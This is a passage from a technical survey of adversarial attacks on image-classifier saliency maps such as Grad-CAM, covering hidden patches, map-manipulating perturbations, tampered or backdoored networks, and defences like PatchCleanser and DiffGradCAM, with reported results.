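| Position | Fixed corner | Fixed corner | Varied | Random |
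| Saliency map | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
| Test of hiding | Average share of heat on the patch | Average share of heat on the patch | Less than half overlap with the highlighted region | Escaping the detector |

Universality alone can't explain the disagreement, because the universal patches of 2019 also hid well from Grad-CAM and usually reached their target class. The patch's position is a more likely reason. A VGG network has separate connections for each location, so a patch that always sits in one corner can exploit the connections for that corner, while a patch that has to work anywhere can't. None of the three studies varied only the position, so this remains a guess.

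The 2019 experiments and SentiNet also measure success differently. In the 2019 experiments, a perfectly even heatmap would count as hiding the patch well. SentiNet treats every point above 15% of the heatmap's maximum as highlighted, so given that heatmap, it would highlight the whole image, including the patch.

Both detectors also rely on the patch fooling the network when they paste it onto other photographs. A patch made for a single image, as in the main 2019 experiment, could therefore pass the second stage of either detector even if the heatmap exposed it. SentiNet's developers acknowledge that image-specific patches may be a challenge. Chen and colleagues also report very limited success in extending Jujutsu to non-targeted attacks, the kind for which hiding the patch did not weaken the attack in 2019. The high detection rates therefore apply mainly to universal patches with a chosen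 target class.

Even within that group, results depend on the set-up. When Chen and colleagues tested SentiNet on ordinary patches covering 5% to 7% of the image, it detected only 73% of them, while Jujutsu detected about 97%. They attribute SentiNet's lower rate to a step that subtracts the heatmaps of other classes to narrow down the suspicious region, which can also remove the patch.

In *We Can Always Catch You*, Liang, Li and Huang (2021) report a result between these extremes for object detectors, which find and label the objects in a scene. They tested patches that stop the detector YOLO from detecting a person. When they greyed out the 15% of pixels with the most Grad-CAM heat, YOLO detected the person in 46 of 50 attacked pictures. After they adjusted the patches to lower their heat, 28 of 50 evaded this defence.

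### Defences that do not use a heatmap

Liang and colleagues also developed a check that doesn't need Grad-CAM. It runs YOLO on a small part of the picture and gradually enlarges that part. In a normal picture, YOLO should keep detecting a person it has found as more of the scene becomes visible. If it stops detecting them, the added area probably contains a patch. This check caught 47 of the 50 adjusted patches and raised no false alarms on 100 clean pictures. It took about 1.5 seconds per picture, compared with 85 milliseconds for the Grad-CAM filter.

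Another approach is to limit how far a patch's influence can spread by using smaller receptive fields. If each cell in VGG-19's last feature maps depended only on its own 16-pixel square, a corner patch could affect 16 cells instead of up to 144. PatchGuard, as Chen and colleagues describe it, uses a network with small fields and masks the region with the strongest evidence for a class. This gives a mathematical guarantee for some images, but small fields also make the network less accurate. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the guaranteed accuracy was only 11.7%. That is a lower bound against any patch the guarantee covers, so it isn't directly comparable with detection rates for particular attacks.

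PatchCleanser leaves the classifier unchanged and masks parts of the image in two rounds. It relies on clean images usually keeping their label when a small part is masked, whereas an attacked image tends to lose its wrong label once a mask covers the patch. Like an occlusion map, it tests how the prediction changes when part of the image is hidden, so keeping the patch dark in the Grad-CAM heatmap doesn't protect the attacker. It also provides a robustness guarantee.

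*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defends vision transformers by looking for unusual tokens, each of which is a list of numbers representing one tile of the picture. It compares the distribution of values in each token with a reference from clean images and scrambles the few tokens that differ most. On ImageNet, a 40-by-40-pixel patch reduced a transformer's accuracy from 80.5% to 3.6%, and the defence restored it to 78.8%. An adaptive attack, which trained patches to have ordinary-looking statistics, lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean level.

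These figures need some caution. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report an impossible accuracy of 100.3% in one table, and their results for attacks with two, three and four patches are identical to those for a different attack with a single patch. They also did not test patches trained to hide from Grad-CAM. A dark heatmap would not directly help such patches evade the defence, which never computes one, but they might still differ from ordinary patches in the statistics it uses.

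## Other attacks on saliency maps

A hidden patch changes the classifier's prediction without showing up in the heatmap. Other attacks change only the heatmap, change only the prediction, or alter the network itself so that its heatmaps are misleading. But a changed heatmap isn't always wrong, because the attack may also have changed the evidence the network uses.

### Same answer, different map

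In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou perturbed images too faintly for a person to notice, which changed the saliency maps a great deal but left the network's predictions the same. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, credit them with introducing this kind of attack and note that it requires access to the model.

A perturbation that leaves a network's answer unchanged may still change the evidence the network relies on. For example, a network may be able to recognise a dog by its face or by its legs. If a perturbation weakens the network's response to the face and strengthens its response to the legs, a saliency map that moves from the face to the legs is correct both times. Showing that the second map is wrong would require separate evidence of what the network relied on, such as how much the score drops when each region is covered.

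Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) took the attack further in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (Ning, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that Dombrowski's team could make a network produce an arbitrary map, and that the team explained this by the geometry of neural networks. A gradient is the slope of the network's output surface at one point. Near a sharp bend in that surface, the slope can change completely while the output hardly changes.

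Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work this out for a network with one layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where w holds the weights and H is the activation function. The gradient map is H′(w·x)w. For a nearby image x′, the change in the map has the bound

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ sup|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

The second derivative H″ measures how sharply H bends. Suppose H sets negative values to zero, as the layers of VGG-19 do, and a tiny perturbation moves w·x from −0.01 to 0.01. The score rises by only 0.01, but the gradient map changes from all zeros to w. Both maps give the slope correctly, and they mislead only a viewer who takes the slope at one point to show what mattered to the answer.

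One possible defence is to make the network smoother. Bhusal and colleagues tried adversarial training and found that it made gradient maps sparser, with more of the total value in fewer pixels. The maps also changed less when they added random noise to the pictures. But the maps changed more relative to the change in the network's class scores, so by this measure they were less stable. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, this instability score rose from 11.03 to 13.12. When Bhusal and colleagues also blurred the feature maps after an early layer, the score fell to 11.77 and the gradient maps stayed almost as sparse. The blurring helped much less on CIFAR-10, where the score was 2.33 with normal training, 2.55 with adversarial training and 2.54 with blurring added.

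Robust training also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to 66.6% when blurring was added. Stability under random noise is also a weaker test than an adaptive attack.

Pesce and colleagues' attack, eXIAA, needs only the classifier's predictions and the saliency maps that come with them, not the network's weights. The attacker takes the class that the classifier ranks second for a picture and finds another picture that the classifier assigns to that class with very high confidence. The map for this second picture shows which of its pixel values matter most, and the attacker blends those values faintly into the first picture.

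The table shows how much the map changes on average, as a percentage of the original map's total value, when the blended values have a weight of 3%. The maps come from DeepLIFT SHAP, a method that compares a picture with a set of reference inputs. For comparison, Pesce and colleagues added random noise instead of pixels from another picture.

| Share of values blended | ResNet-18, eXIAA | ResNet-18, noise | Vision transformer, eXIAA | Vision transformer, noise |
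|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 71.9% | 31.5% |
| 80% | 67.4% | 53.5% | 120.5% | 59.0% |

In all of these cases, the classifier's confidence in its original answer changed by less than 2.5 percentage points on average. The blended pixels carry evidence for another class, so part of the change in the map may be accurate. Random noise carries no such evidence, but when the share of blended values was small, it changed ResNet-18's maps about as much as the attack did. This suggests that the maps were already unstable, and it means that choosing the pixels carefully added little on ResNet-18. On the vision transformer, the attack changed the maps about twice as much as noise did.

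*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacks the saliency maps of CLIP, a model that labels a picture by measuring how well it matches various texts. The maps score each tile of the picture by its similarity to a text. The attack, X-Shift, makes faint changes to the picture that move the highlighted area without changing the label. In one example, the highlighted area moved from a bench to the background, but the label remained "bench".

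The attack's strength varied by dataset. Babadi and Karimipour measured the overlap between the most highlighted tiles before and after the attack, where 1 means no change. Across three versions of CLIP, the overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet and 0.56 to 0.61 on the everyday scenes of MS-COCO. It was 0.73 to 0.87 on the captioned photographs of Flickr30k, so most of the highlighted tiles there stayed the same. No label's probability changed by more than 0.004 on average.

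Babadi and Karimipour call the attack "grey-box", but it needs the model's gradients, which usually means having the weights. CLIP's weights are public. One of their tests also casts doubt on how the attack works. When they removed the loss term designed to move the map, the overlap between the two maps fell from 0.79 to 0.72, so the map moved more without that term. The overlap doesn't show which map better reflects what CLIP relied on.

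### Different answer, same map

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduces ADV², an attack that trains faint perturbations to give a picture both a wrong label and a saliency map of the attacker's choice. Like the hidden patch's loss, its loss has one term for the label and one for the map. The attack requires full access to both the classifier and the explanation method.

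They tested ADV² on four unlike methods:

- Gradient maps show how sensitive the output is to each pixel.
- CAM uses the last feature maps.
- RTS is a separate network trained to draw maps.
- MASK searches for the parts of a picture whose removal most lowers the class's probability.

The attack produced the chosen wrong label in 96% to 100% of cases when tested on two classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet pictures each. The maps resembled those of the clean pictures, with an average overlap above 0.5 for every method and above 0.9 for RTS. On a classifier for skin lesions, the overlap was above 0.62 for all four methods, so a doctor checking a wrong diagnosis against the map would see much the same highlighted area as before the attack.

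The unchanged map could still be correct, because the perturbation covers the whole picture and the false evidence may lie on the main object. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to make the maps show a rectangle or circle at a random position and angle. The wrong label still appeared in 99% to 100% of cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the CAM maps differed on average by 0.04 from the chosen shape and by 0.50 from the clean image's map. An attacker can thus choose the label and the highlighted area almost independently, though the perturbation might have created real evidence inside the shape.

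Zhang and colleagues attribute this freedom to a "prediction-interpretation gap". They argue that each method captures only one aspect of the classifier's behaviour, so an attacker can make that method's map look normal without restoring the rest of the behaviour. If so, an attack on one method should often fail on the others. The table shows the average difference between the clean and attacked maps on ResNet-50, where 0 means the maps are identical. The last column is for an ordinary attack that ignores the maps.

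| Map compared | Attack on gradient map | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | Ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Each attack preserved the map it was trained against much better than it preserved the other maps. Perturbations trained against CAM still changed the MASK and RTS maps less than an ordinary attack did. Patches trained to stay hidden in Grad-CAM maps were also partly hidden in occlusion maps.

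Zhang and colleagues suggest using several dissimilar saliency methods as a defence, since an attack that preserves one map will probably disturb another. They did not build or test such a system. Different methods often disagree about clean images too, so disagreement alone doesn't reveal an attack. An adaptive attacker could also add every method's map to the loss.

An adaptive version of ADV² mostly evaded feature squeezing, a defence that simplifies a picture and checks whether its label changes. Light blurring had exposed about 99% of the original ADV² pictures trained against MASK and RTS. When the attack was also trained to keep the same label on the blurred picture, detection fell to 16.5% for MASK and 3.4% for RTS, and the saliency maps still resembled the clean ones almost as closely as before.

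Another of their defences trains the explanation method on attacked pictures as well as clean ones. A version of RTS trained this way produced visibly different maps for clean and attacked pictures. Grad-CAM has no trainable parts of its own, so the same defence would require retraining the classifier.

ADV² needs a new perturbation for each picture. Ning and colleagues instead trained a generator network to produce universal perturbations, each of which can be applied to any picture, that keep the maps close to the clean ones. On ImageNet with DenseNet-121, their best perturbations for preserving the Grad-CAM map changed the label of 77.5% of pictures, about as many as two ordinary universal attacks did. The clean and attacked Grad-CAM maps had an overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.36 and 0.46 for the ordinary attacks. This gain is modest, and the maps still visibly change a good deal. When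 they made a separate perturbation for each picture, the overlap was 0.66, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary attack.

### Altered networks

A network's supplier can make its saliency maps misleading without changing the input images. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race. The developer retrains the model to hide this bias from the explanation rather than remove it, then submits the model to a regulator.

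Heo and colleagues retrained three ImageNet classifiers with a penalty on the classifiers' saliency maps. One version was meant to move the Grad-CAM heat to the border of every picture. By their threshold, this worked on 89.2% of test pictures for VGG-19, 97.3% for ResNet-50 and 81.8% for DenseNet-121, and accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. The largest drop was 3.1 points across all their attacks on these classifiers that targeted Grad-CAM or a second method, layer-wise relevance propagation. Heo and colleagues also tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire engine" in pictures containing both. When the penalty used Grad-CAM, the swap mostly worked on ResNet-50 but almost never on DenseNet-121.

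Retraining could have changed what the network relied on, in which case the new maps might be correct. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet-121 retrained to remove Grad-CAM heat from the areas that had been brightest. They disturbed parts of 10,000 pictures in the order of importance given by the old or the new maps. Using the old maps' order harmed the predictions of the original and retrained networks almost equally, while using the new maps' order did less harm than choosing areas at random. The retrained network therefore still relied on much the same areas as before, and its new maps were wrong. This test gives stronger evidence that the maps were wrong than a change in the maps alone would, but it covers only one network and one version of the attack.

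Adversarially training a ResNet-50 did not prevent Heo and colleagues from moving its Grad-CAM heat to the border as well. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the input, was harder to fool. They could produce a convincing false SmoothGrad map only with a loss of about 10% in VGG-19's top-5 accuracy, which measures how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) got almost complete control of Grad-CAM without retraining. They added one feature map to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and gave it very large values in the shape they wanted the heatmap to show. Large weights connect this map to the next layer, and a fixed bias subtracts exactly what it contributes, so the class scores stay the same. But Grad-CAM multiplies the large activations by a large gradient and ignores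 the bias, so the heatmap shows the chosen shape, such as a smiley face, whatever the picture contains.

VGG-16's accuracy was 71.592% before Viering and colleagues modified the network and 71.594% after, a difference they attribute to rounding. The modified network's Grad-CAM maps are clearly wrong, because the added feature map is the same for every picture and can't explain why the network tells one from another. The attacker has to change the network's architecture as well as its weights, and they concede that anyone who inspects the architecture could discover the tampering. They don't conclude that Grad-CAM fails on normally trained networks.

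In another version, the tampered network gives normal heatmaps until someone puts small smiley stickers in the picture. The heat then moves to the stickers, although the network is as accurate on these pictures as the original. The stickers draw heat without causing the answer, which is the reverse of how a hidden patch works.

The stickers trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern. Viering and colleagues built their backdoor a year before Fang and Choromanska (2020), who present theirs as the first of this kind in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*. Fang and Choromanska's attack requires control of the training but no change to the architecture. Their trigger for pictures of birds was a common photo filter, and for chest X-rays it was the wavy interference lines that appear when someone photographs a screen.

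On the X-ray network, the trigger moved the Grad-CAM heat to the border in 83.7% of pictures, while 99.9% of clean pictures kept a correct map by Fang and Choromanska's measure. The network detected disease in clean pictures as well as before. Fang and Choromanska also trained networks that fooled Grad-CAM, a gradient map and a third method at the same time, so using several methods together is not a reliable defence when the attacker controls the training.

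Fang and Choromanska tested four defences designed for backdoors that change a model's answers and concluded that none was effective. One of them, Neural Cleanse, flagged none of the attacked networks, which is unsurprising because it looks for triggers that change the label. Removing noise from the X-rays worked better than their conclusion suggests. It cut the success rate of the border attack from 83.7% to 17.5% and only slightly reduced the network's ability to detect disease. When the attack only had to lower the heat on the important areas, the rate fell less, from 88.0% to 53.8%.

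### Contrastive maps

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, trace part of the weakness to Grad-CAM's use of a single class score. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but a feature map that adds the same amount to every score can still get a large weight in Grad-CAM. DiffGradCAM therefore replaces the class score yᶜ with a contrast. In its most reliable version, this is

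Δᶜ = yᶜ − (average score of all the other classes).

The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM. Anything that raises all the scores equally cancels out. Viering and colleagues' sticker backdoor depends on a branch that adds the same small term to every class's score, so by the formula, DiffGradCAM would give the false feature map a weight of zero.

Piland and colleagues tested their remedy on networks they had retrained to produce heatmaps that highlight the border of the picture. They sized this border so that the false maps would be about as concentrated as those of some real models. The table shows the mean squared difference between each method's maps before and after the retraining, so a lower number means the method was harder to fool. Grad-CAM++ is an older variant that weights each location separately.

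| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++ | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

The contrast helped Grad-CAM resist the retraining considerably better on three networks but not on ConvNeXt, the most recent of the four. It made little difference to Grad-CAM++, which on the same three networks already resisted the retraining about as well as Grad-CAM did with the contrast. The comparison doesn't show whether the stable maps were correct.

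Piland and colleagues report no adaptive attack on DiffGradCAM. One seems feasible, since an attacker could put the contrastive map in the penalty, as Heo and colleagues did with Grad-CAM. DiffGradCAM is also unlikely to expose a hidden patch, because a patch attack leaves the network unchanged. On networks nobody had tampered with, its maps for ordinary photographs differed from Grad-CAM's by less than 0.001.
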